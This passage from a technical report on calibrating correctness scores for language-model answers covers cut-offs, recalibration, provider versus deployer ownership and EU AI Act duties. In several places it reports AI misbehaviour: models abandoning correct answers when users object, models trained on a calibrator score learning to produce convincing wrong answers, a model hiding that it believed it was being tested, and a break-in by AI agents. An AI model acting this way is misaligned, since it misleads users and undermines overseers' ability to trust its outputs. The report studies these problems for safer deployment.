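$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The new odds are the old odds times the new base odds, divided by the old base odds. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4. The base odds fall from 7/3 to 2/3, so the new odds are 4 × (2/3)/(7/3) = 8/7, which is a probability of 0.53, as before. On the log-odds scale, the correction shifts every score by the same amount, so it is Platt scaling with α fixed at 1.

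The correction assumes that right answers are scored as they were before, and that wrong answers are too. It fails if, for example, errors in the new domain are more plausible. Suppose 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones now score 0.80. Then 240 right answers and 360 wrong ones have that score, so the true probability that such an answer is right is 0.40, but the correction would still give 0.53.

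The probe that Kyriakou and colleagues moved from French to Russian is probably a real case of this failure. The answering model was only slightly less accurate in Russian, so the formula lowers a score by at most 0.07, but the probe's calibration error on Global-MMLU rose by 0.26.

### How far 100 labels go

Hayes and colleagues recalibrated *Pinocchio* for four open models not used in its training, using 100 graded answers and testing on the rest. Platt scaling lowered the pooled calibration error from 0.259 to 0.076, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.058. In the missing-domain test, Platt scaling had the lower error, 0.050 compared with 0.080, so neither method is always better.

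These results for new models are averages over 25 random splits of the data. A deployer has only one sample, and 100 labels reveal little about any one band of scores. Suppose 30 of the 100 answers score near 0.9, and 27 of them are right. The Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with an observed share p̂ out of n answers:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

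At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), 27 right out of 30 gives a range of about 74% to 97%. With ten times as many labels, 270 right out of 300, the range would narrow to about 86% to 93%.

The accuracy-shift correction needs only one new number, the accuracy, but the estimate of it is uncertain too. If 40 of 100 graded answers are right, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 31% to 50%, which puts the corrected value of the 0.80 score between 0.43 and 0.63.

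A sample of 100 is also too small to check whether recalibration has worked. If the answers are split into ten bands of ten, the observed accuracy in a typical band will be about 10 points from its true value by chance alone. Even perfectly calibrated scores would show a calibration error of around 0.1, which is higher than either result for *Pinocchio*. Xiao and colleagues used about 700 labels to recalibrate scores on TriviaQA and tested the result on several thousand other answers. Whoever collects the labels should set some aside for testing.

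### Choosing a cut-off

Let c be the cost of releasing a wrong answer and d the cost of deferring, which means sending the answer to a reviewer. A right answer costs nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, releasing it costs (1 − p)c on average. Releasing is cheaper than deferring when (1 − p)c < d, so the rule is to answer if:

$$p > 1 - \frac{d}{c}$$

If a review costs 10 dollars and a released error costs 40, the cut-off is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. An answer with a score of 0.80 is released without review, at an expected cost of 8 dollars. But if accuracy has fallen from 70% to 40% and the corrected probability is 0.53, releasing the answer costs almost 19 dollars on average, and the deployer should have paid for the review. If an error cost 100 dollars, the cut-off would be 0.90. The true accuracy of the band with 27 right answers out of 30 could be well above or below that,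 so those 30 labels would not be enough to decide whether to release its answers.

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they let through a wrong answer with probability r, deferring costs d + rc and the cut-off falls to 1 − r − d/c. With r = 0.1 and an error cost of 40 dollars, the cut-off is 0.65.

The cost of an error is often the hardest number to obtain, and leaving it out can make automation look too good. Hayes and colleagues modelled a telehealth service using 1,006 answers to benchmark questions, assuming that a physician's review costs $25, a nurse's $10 and an automatic reply 50 cents. Routing answers by score cut the total from $25,150, the cost of sending everything to a physician, to $11,654. But 26 wrong answers went out without review, and the total leaves out the cost of those errors. The saving is about $519 for each unreviewed wrong answer. If such an error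 costs more than that on average, this routing is worse than sending everything to a physician, even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

Applying the cut-off in software is more predictable than letting the answering model decide when to abstain, because the model's cut-off depends on its training and the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer and a prompt that urged caution. GPT-4o behaved as if it had a cut-off near 77%, with a gradual transition on either side. The study also told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence. With the first prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until that level reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings.

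### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers without deferring, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For N answers and a cut-off t:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{p_i > t\}}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\#\{p_i > t \text{ and wrong}\}}{\#\{p_i > t\}}$$

In the GPT-4o experiment, the model answered 43.4% of the questions and got 30.9% of those wrong, compared with 36.3% when it had to answer every question. Declining more than half the questions therefore reduced its error rate by only 5.4 percentage points. A cut-off on its token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.90, should have removed more of the errors while leaving the same share of questions answered.

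The ranking determines which combinations of coverage and risk are possible, and Platt scaling does not change them. Calibration lets the deployer predict which combination a given cut-off t will produce. If the probabilities are accurate, risk is the average of 1 − p over the released answers, where p is an answer's predicted probability of being correct. This average is lower than 1 − t because most released answers have a p above t, so a deployer who wants an overall risk of 5% can use a cut-off below 0.95.

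At a risk of 5%, Xiao and colleagues' generalized calibrator allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own P(True) and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on a single model. The second comparison is more informative because Llama3-70B's P(True) ranked its MMLU answers only slightly better than chance.

On the harder questions in *Pinocchio*, where about half the answers were wrong, coverage at 5% risk was 14% for GPT-5-mini, 17% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Qwen3.5. At 10% risk, coverage rose to between 27% and 35%. At 17% coverage, the system would release only about 17 of every 100 graded answers. Showing with 95% confidence that risk is below 5% requires 59 released answers even if none are wrong, which means grading about 350.

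### When a user disagrees

A stored score can also help when a user objects to an answer without giving a reason, since models often give way. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) replied "I think that's wrong" to Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 200 trivia questions. The model abandoned 71 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about images. When a user asserted something false, the models abandoned right answers 6 to 73 percentage points more often than in a control without an assertion.

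Stated confidence is a poor guide during such exchanges. In Tran's test, it fell by an average of 0.16 after the user objected, but it also fell by 0.10 when the user agreed with the answer. Phi-4's stated confidence rose whether the user agreed or objected. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent Llama-3.1-8B persuasive messages after it had answered TriviaQA questions, and the calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.42. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), confidence declined over successive rounds of persuasion when the model eventually changed its answer.

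A score computed from the question and the first answer stays the same however often the user objects. The system can show it to the user, keep the answer if the score is high, and offer a review if it is low. The system has to compute the score before the user objects. In Tran's test, the AUROC of a probe trained on first answers fell from 0.848 to 0.649 when the probe was run again after a user had argued for a wrong answer. If the model changes its answer, the new answer needs its own score.

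Even a fixed score may be too high for disputed answers, because users probably object more often to wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time overall but only 50% when users object. The accuracy-shift correction would lower a score of 0.90 to 0.69, if its assumption holds.

New evidence is different because the score was computed without it. Tran gave models a retrieved sentence after they had repeated a wrong answer. Sentences containing the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of these errors, while sentences without it corrected at most 12% and could also make models abandon right answers. The deployer can't tell from the old score which kind of sentence a user has supplied. The model's reaction isn't a reliable test either, because Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that models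 gave opposing advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified. Someone has to check the evidence, or the deployer needs a calibrator trained on answers that take such evidence into account.

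## Who should own the calibrator at deployment

A deployer that wants to set a cut-off needs a score for each answer, graded answers to its own users' questions and an estimate of how much harm an error does. Often no single party has all three. The provider, the company that supplies the answering model, can read the hidden states but does not know how much harm a wrong answer would do in a hospital. The hospital can estimate this, though it usually sees only the model's text. No study appears to have tested which of them should own the calibrator, so the case for each has to rest on evidence about access, accuracy, incentives and law.

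### What ownership covers

Several parties can share the work of running a calibrator, which involves at least six jobs: training it, holding the graded answers, setting the cut-off, deciding who sees the scores, updating it when the answering model changes, and taking responsibility for its errors.

Whoever holds the graded answers has the most independence. A hospital that has them can test any score, including one the provider sells, instead of having to trust it. The hospital may not want to share them with the provider, because if the provider trains on them, later versions of the model may do well on those questions without doing better on new ones.

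The right cut-off depends on how much harm errors do, which differs between customers. A provider that applied one cut-off to everybody would hold back too many answers from customers for whom errors do little harm, or release too many to customers for whom they do serious harm. Customers also need to see the scores, because they can't recalibrate if they receive only a verdict such as "release" or "review".

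A calibrator can become less accurate when the answering model changes. Hayes and colleagues trained versions of their calibrator on two models' answers and tested each on a third model. The average AUROC was 0.843, 0.035 lower than when the training covered all three. Ranking was only modestly worse, but the probabilities can also shift, so whoever handles updates needs new graded answers each time the model changes.

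Responsibility for errors is hard to assign one answer at a time. About 3 in 100 answers scored 0.97 should be wrong, so a single mistake doesn't prove that the calibrator failed. Among 1,000 such answers, a buyer should expect about 30 errors, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 41. Sixty errors would be strong evidence that the scores are too high. A contract can therefore guarantee an error rate over many answers, but not the correctness of any single high-scoring one.

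### What providers let customers see

Hayes and colleagues write that closed-source providers do not expose hidden states and increasingly withhold token probabilities for recent models too. In their example, a physician asks GPT whether two medications interact and gets a confident, wrong answer, and nothing in the API response flags the mistake.

A customer in this position can build a question-only predictor or an answer reader, but not a probe. If the customer can't get token probabilities either, it also lacks a signal that takes little compute and often beat probes on short answers in new domains. Access can differ between models and change with a new version, so a deployer that relies on token probabilities should get the provider to commit to returning them in future versions.

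Mitiga's *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* reports that laboratories had not met the company's request for a feed of their models' internal states. Mitiga sells security monitoring and would benefit from such a feed, and its blog is weak evidence about the whole industry. Still, its report is consistent with what Hayes and colleagues describe.

A provider could run a probe and return its score, one number per answer, alongside the text without releasing any hidden states. Customers could then recalibrate the score and measure how well it ranks their answers, although they could not inspect how the provider produced it.

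### The case for the provider

The provider's main advantages are cost and timing. It already has the hidden states, so running a probe adds almost no cost. It also knows when a new model version is coming and can retrain the calibrator before release. A customer may learn of the change only when its calibrator's scores start to drift.

Providers already score live traffic for other purposes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic's Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The conversation is still in the model's cache, so the assessment takes only a short instruction and a few output tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

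The same step could ask the model whether its answer is correct, with similarly little overhead. That would be a form of P(True), which can be unreliable. Gemma 3 27B, for example, labeled most of its wrong answers as correct. The 78% figure measures agreement with another automated classifier, and a correctness score would need to be tested against something better, such as answers graded by people.

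*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They are meant to catch misaligned behavior, so they are evidence that a provider can run such a system on live traffic, but not that the system can detect factual errors.

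Lindsey's reason for wanting these monitors could also apply to calibrators. Anthropic's researchers worry that a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less informative as more of its thinking goes unwritten. They found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Calibrators that read the model's answer may rely partly on mistakes in its written reasoning. If models write out less of their reasoning, the provider's access to hidden states could become more useful.

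So far, though, the measured advantage of hidden states is small. Ashuach and colleagues found a slight benefit on factual questions where models disagreed and none in mathematics. The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters. On this evidence, convenience is a stronger reason for providers to own the calibrator than any knowledge that nobody else can obtain.

A provider that owned the calibrator would have a conflict of interest, because it would be grading its own product. Low scores could lead customers to pay for more reviews or try a rival's model. The provider could make the scores look good without falsifying anything, either by calibrating them on questions easier than the customer's or by advertising a pooled AUROC that mostly reflects differences between subjects.

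Commercial pressure can also encourage providers to report honest scores, because a hospital may cancel its contract if it catches a provider inflating them. But hospitals have to grade enough answers to notice the inflation, and a hospital that bought the provider's score to avoid grading won't have done so.

### What happens when the provider trains on the score

A provider that owns a calibrator may also use it to improve the answering model by rewarding high-scoring answers during training. This can raise accuracy, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that an answer is right. The calibrator learned which features of the model's past answers correlated with correctness, and training on the score rewards those features even when the answer is wrong.

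Suppose a model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and the calibrator scores each answer high or low. The provider then trains the model to get high scores. After training, all the right answers score high. Of the 240 wrong answers that used to score low, 60 become right, 120 are still wrong but now score high, and 60 are still wrong and still score low.

| | Before training | After training |
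|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a high score | 630 | 760 |
| Right answers with a low score | 70 | 0 |
| Wrong answers with a high score | 60 | 180 |
| Wrong answers with a low score | 240 | 60 |

The model's accuracy has risen from 70% to 76%, so the provider can truthfully report an improvement. But only 81% of high-scoring answers are now right, down from 91%, and a deployer that releases all of them now releases three times as many errors. AUROC has fallen from 0.85 to 0.625. Recalibration can correct the probability attached to a high score but cannot separate the 180 convincing errors from the right answers.

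All of this can happen without bad faith. A developer who filters training examples by the score, or picks the model version with the highest average score, applies a milder form of the same pressure. If the calibrator is an answer reader, the model may learn to write in a style that gets high scores. Pinocchio's worst mistakes already included many wrong answers that were plausible and well written. If the calibrator is a probe, training may change the hidden states so that the probe gives wrong answers high scores.

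This problem arises when the calibrator's estimate replaces the correctness grade in the reward. Training a model to state its confidence honestly doesn't have to cause it, because methods such as RLCR base the reward on whether the answer was right.

A provider can protect itself by keeping a second calibrator and a set of graded questions that it never uses for training or for choosing between model versions. If the calibrator score used in training rises much faster than accuracy on those questions, the model has probably learned to write answers that score well whether or not they are correct. Customers cannot see whether the provider has held these back, which is one reason to involve an outside party.

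### The case for the deployer

The deployer has the questions its users ask and can decide what counts as a correct answer. A hospital, for example, may have its own dosing rules and list of approved drugs. A reply that agrees with a general textbook could still be wrong at that hospital, and a calibrator trained on the textbook's answers would score it too highly.

A deployer can start with an existing calibrator instead of building one. Hayes and colleagues released theirs and advise users to test it on a labelled sample from the intended deployment, then recalibrate it or train it further, depending on the result.

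The two remedies differ greatly in cost. At $10 per graded answer, the roughly 100 labels that Hayes and colleagues used for recalibration would cost a hospital $1,000. Their calibrator reached 91% of its full performance when trained on 2,000 examples, which would cost $20,000 to label. Further training of a calibrator that already works elsewhere might need fewer labels, but their experiment does not show how many.

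A ready-made calibrator can also have limits that matter in a particular workplace. Pinocchio's training data is only in English. The software cuts questions to 1,500 characters and answers to 800, so a warning near the end of a long reply about a drug may not reach the calibrator.

Labels can mislead a deployer if they come only from routine reviews. Reviewers see only the answers that scored below the cut-off, so their corrections don't measure errors among the released answers. If the model starts making mistakes convincing enough to score above the cut-off, reviewers will never see them. The deployer also needs to have a reviewer check a random sample of released answers. With 600 released answers a month, checking 5% of them gives 30 labels, so even if the reviewer found no errors, it would take two months to show that the error rate was below 5%.

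Small deployers may find it difficult to collect enough graded answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, collecting 100 errors takes about 2,000 graded answers. A local clinic could take years to gather that many, and the provider might replace the model several times in the meantime.

The deployer has better incentives than the provider, but other people may still bear much of the harm from wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs a hospital 50 dollars in staff time and causes another 150 dollars of harm to patients, while reviewing an answer costs 10 dollars. The hospital minimizes its own costs by releasing answers without review when their probability of being correct is above 0.80, but including the harm to patients raises that cut-off to 0.95. A hospital that owns the calibrator could therefore release too many answers even if every probability is accurate.

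### The case for an independent party

An independent organisation can put the same questions to several providers' models and grade all the replies by the same standard. The providers' own scores cannot be compared in this way, because each provider may have used different questions and graders.

Access to several models' answers may also produce a better calibrator. In an early experiment by Hayes and colleagues, calibrators trained on one model's answers had AUROCs between 0.672 and 0.759 on other models, while those trained on two models' answers averaged 0.843. The higher average may partly reflect a larger training set. Still, a calibrator trained on many models' answers is more likely to keep working when a deployer changes provider.

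An independent calibrator's scores may not be useful. Hayes and colleagues also tested Jev, a decision model that the company TypeSafe sells through an API. Without training for the task, Jev had an AUROC of 0.666 on their text questions, and they concluded that it did not provide a usable correctness signal. A buyer should test an independent calibrator as carefully as one from the model's provider.

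An outside auditor can check whether scores match accuracy with only new questions, the model's answers, the scores and a way to grade the answers. To find out why a score fails, or whether the provider has trained the model on it, the auditor needs to see training records and perhaps the model's internals.

Research on other kinds of audit suggests that access to a model's internals can help auditors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool trained to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool exposed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the tool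 did better than the baselines.

These findings come from Anthropic's own researchers and concern a model's beliefs and behavior. They do not show that an outsider with access to hidden states would find more wrong answers, and no study appears to have tested this by comparing outside auditors with and without such access.

An auditor may lack the access it needs even when a company invites it to work on site. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation that followed a July 2026 break-in by AI agents at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations, spent six days on site and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Similarly, if a provider withdrew a model before a calibrator was audited, nobody could put new questions to the model for the audit.

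monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose a more regular arrangement in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. They announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Their proposal covers monitors that detect misbehaving agents, but evaluators could test a claim about a correctness score in the same way.

An auditor also needs funding. If it depends on fees from providers, it may hesitate to publish a bad result. If deployers pay instead, each has an incentive to wait for the others to fund the work and then read the results. Membership fees from a whole profession, or public money, would reduce both problems.

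The auditor must also use test questions that the model hasn't been trained on. Every question it sends through an ordinary API reaches the provider, which could store it and later train on it. The auditor can write new questions for each round or get a contract that forbids the provider from storing its questions.

### Dividing the jobs

Since no party has everything the job needs, dividing the work looks better than giving it all to one owner. For example, the provider could return a raw score with each answer, the deployer could recalibrate it, and an independent party could audit both steps.

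| Job | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training the calibrator | Provider | It has the hidden states and can cheaply score every answer |
| Holding the graded answers | Deployer, with a separate test set held by the auditor | The provider cannot train on questions it does not have |
| Setting the cut-off | Deployer | It knows the costs of reviews and errors |
| Seeing the scores | Deployer and auditor, as well as the provider | Both need them to check the provider's claims |
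| Updating after a model change | Provider retrains, deployer recalibrates | The new model may shift both the ranking and the probabilities |
| Answering for errors | Provider for the ranking, deployer for the cut-off | Recalibration cannot repair a poor ranking |

The last row matters because dividing the work can let each party blame the others. A provider could say that the hospital chose the wrong cut-off, and the hospital could reply that the score was worthless. They can avoid much of this by agreeing on a test in advance. The provider might promise an AUROC of at least 0.80 on the auditor's questions, measured within each subject so that differences in difficulty between subjects do not inflate it. The deployer would be responsible for converting the calibrator's scores into accurate probabilities and choosing a sensible cut-off.

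The contract should also require the provider to announce new versions of the model or the calibrator, and to disclose whether it uses the score in training. The auditor needs permission to run new questions and to keep testing an old version for some time after the provider replaces it. Without these terms, the deployer could recalibrate a score and then receive a different score under the same name a month later.

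A deployer can run its own calibrator, one that reads the model's answers, alongside the provider's score. The two will share some mistakes, but a provider that has never seen the deployer's calibrator cannot train against it. If a growing number of answers score high with the provider and low with the deployer, the deployer has a reason to grade more of those answers.

If a provider refuses to return any score, the deployer can still train or buy a text-based calibrator and have an outsider test it. Present evidence suggests that the deployer would lose little accuracy by doing this.

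### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on suppliers and users of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts the finished system on the market, which may be a software firm that builds on another company's language model. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text after this year's amendments.

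Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, give deployers the information they need to interpret the output. Article 14 requires the provider to enable human overseers to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

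A calibrator could help a provider meet these duties, but none of the articles requires a probability for each answer. Such a probability is much more useful to a reviewer than an overall accuracy figure, because a system that is 90% accurate overall might be right 98% of the time on common drugs and 70% of the time on rare ones.

Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Logs that include questions and answers could provide data for a calibrator, but the article does not require the deployer to grade the answers.

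Under Article 25, a deployer legally becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk. The original provider must then share information about known limitations and failure modes and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", which could help the deployer get better scores. The original provider has neither duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

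When a company builds a high-risk product on another firm's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. The article requiring this agreement mentions neither hidden states nor confidence scores, so the company would have to negotiate for them.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. The amendment also made breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25 punishable by fines. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three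 days later.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Companies will also need technical standards for measuring accuracy, and these are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others were still in development.

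Article 26 of the EU AI Act treats a financial institution as having met the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. A bank that wants to know who may validate its calibrator therefore has to consult those rules and its own supervisor.

Article 28 of the Act is a precedent for separating assessment from approval. It governs the national authorities that approve the bodies which check high-risk systems. The people who decide whether to approve a body must be different from those who assessed it, and the authority may not sell consultancy services. A similar rule for calibrators would stop an auditor from advising a provider on how to raise its scores and then certifying those scores.

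### A hospital that uses a closed model

An example with invented figures shows how the arrangements differ. A hospital's staff ask a closed model 1,000 questions about medication each month, and 900 of the answers are right. A pharmacist's review costs 10 dollars and catches every error. An unreviewed wrong answer costs 200 dollars on average, counting harm to patients, so review is worth paying for when the probability that an answer is right is below 0.95. Reviewing every answer would cost 10,000 dollars a month.

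If the provider owns the calibrator, the hospital receives a score with every answer and can start at once. The provider has calibrated the score on general medical questions. The hospital releases the 600 answers that score above 0.95. Their average score is 0.97, so it expects about 18 errors. But its questions involve more unusual drug combinations than the provider's, and 36 of the released answers are wrong.

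The score still ranks answers usefully. The 400 answers with the highest scores contain 8 errors, the next 200 contain 28, and the remaining 400 contain 64. If the hospital recalibrated the score, it would find that only 86% of the answers in the middle group were right, and it would send that group to the pharmacists.

| Policy | Answers released | Errors released | Reviews | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
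| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Use the provider's score as supplied | 600 | 36 | 400 | $11,200 |
| Recalibrate the score first | 400 | 8 | 600 | $7,600 |

Using the score as supplied costs the hospital more than reviewing every answer. Nobody would notice this from the pharmacists' work, because they see only the 400 lowest-scoring answers.

To find the problem, the hospital could grade a random 200 of the 600 released answers for $2,000. About 67 would come from the middle group, and about 9 of those would be wrong. The Wilson interval for that group's true accuracy would be 76% to 93%, so its answers clearly should go to the pharmacists. The other 133 would come from the top group and contain about 3 errors, for an interval of 94% to 99%. The hospital would need more labels to be confident that the top group's accuracy is above 95%.

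If the hospital owns the calibrator, it can run an open answer reader on its own computers and recalibrate it on the same kind of labels. If the reader ranks answers as well as the provider's score did, the monthly cost would again be 7,600 dollars. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the hospital's labels, whoever built the score. The hospital can also avoid sharing patients' details with another company. But it has to employ someone to maintain the software, and it may not hear about a new version of the answering model until the answers have changed.

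An independent party, such as a pharmacists' association, could collect graded answers from ten similar hospitals. If each contributed 200, about 1,330 of the 2,000 answers would fall in the top group, with perhaps 27 errors. The estimate of that group's accuracy would narrow to between 97% and 99%, which is enough to justify releasing the group's answers. The association could also put the same questions to a rival provider's model and publish the comparison.

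The pooled figure may not apply to every member. A children's hospital asks about doses that the other nine rarely use, and errors on those questions could have little effect on the average, so each hospital would still have to check a sample of its own answers. The hospitals would also need to remove patients' details before sharing any questions, and agree on how to pay for the work.

With the jobs divided, the provider would supply the score, the hospital would recalibrate it and set the cut-off, and the association would test it on questions the provider had never seen. If the provider then announces a new model, the hospital runs some recent questions through both versions and has pharmacists grade a sample of the new answers, including some with high scores. Until it has enough labels to recalibrate, the hospital either keeps using the old version or sends every answer from the new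 one to a pharmacist. The association checks whether scores have risen more than accuracy between the two versions. If they have, it can ask the provider whether it used the score in training.
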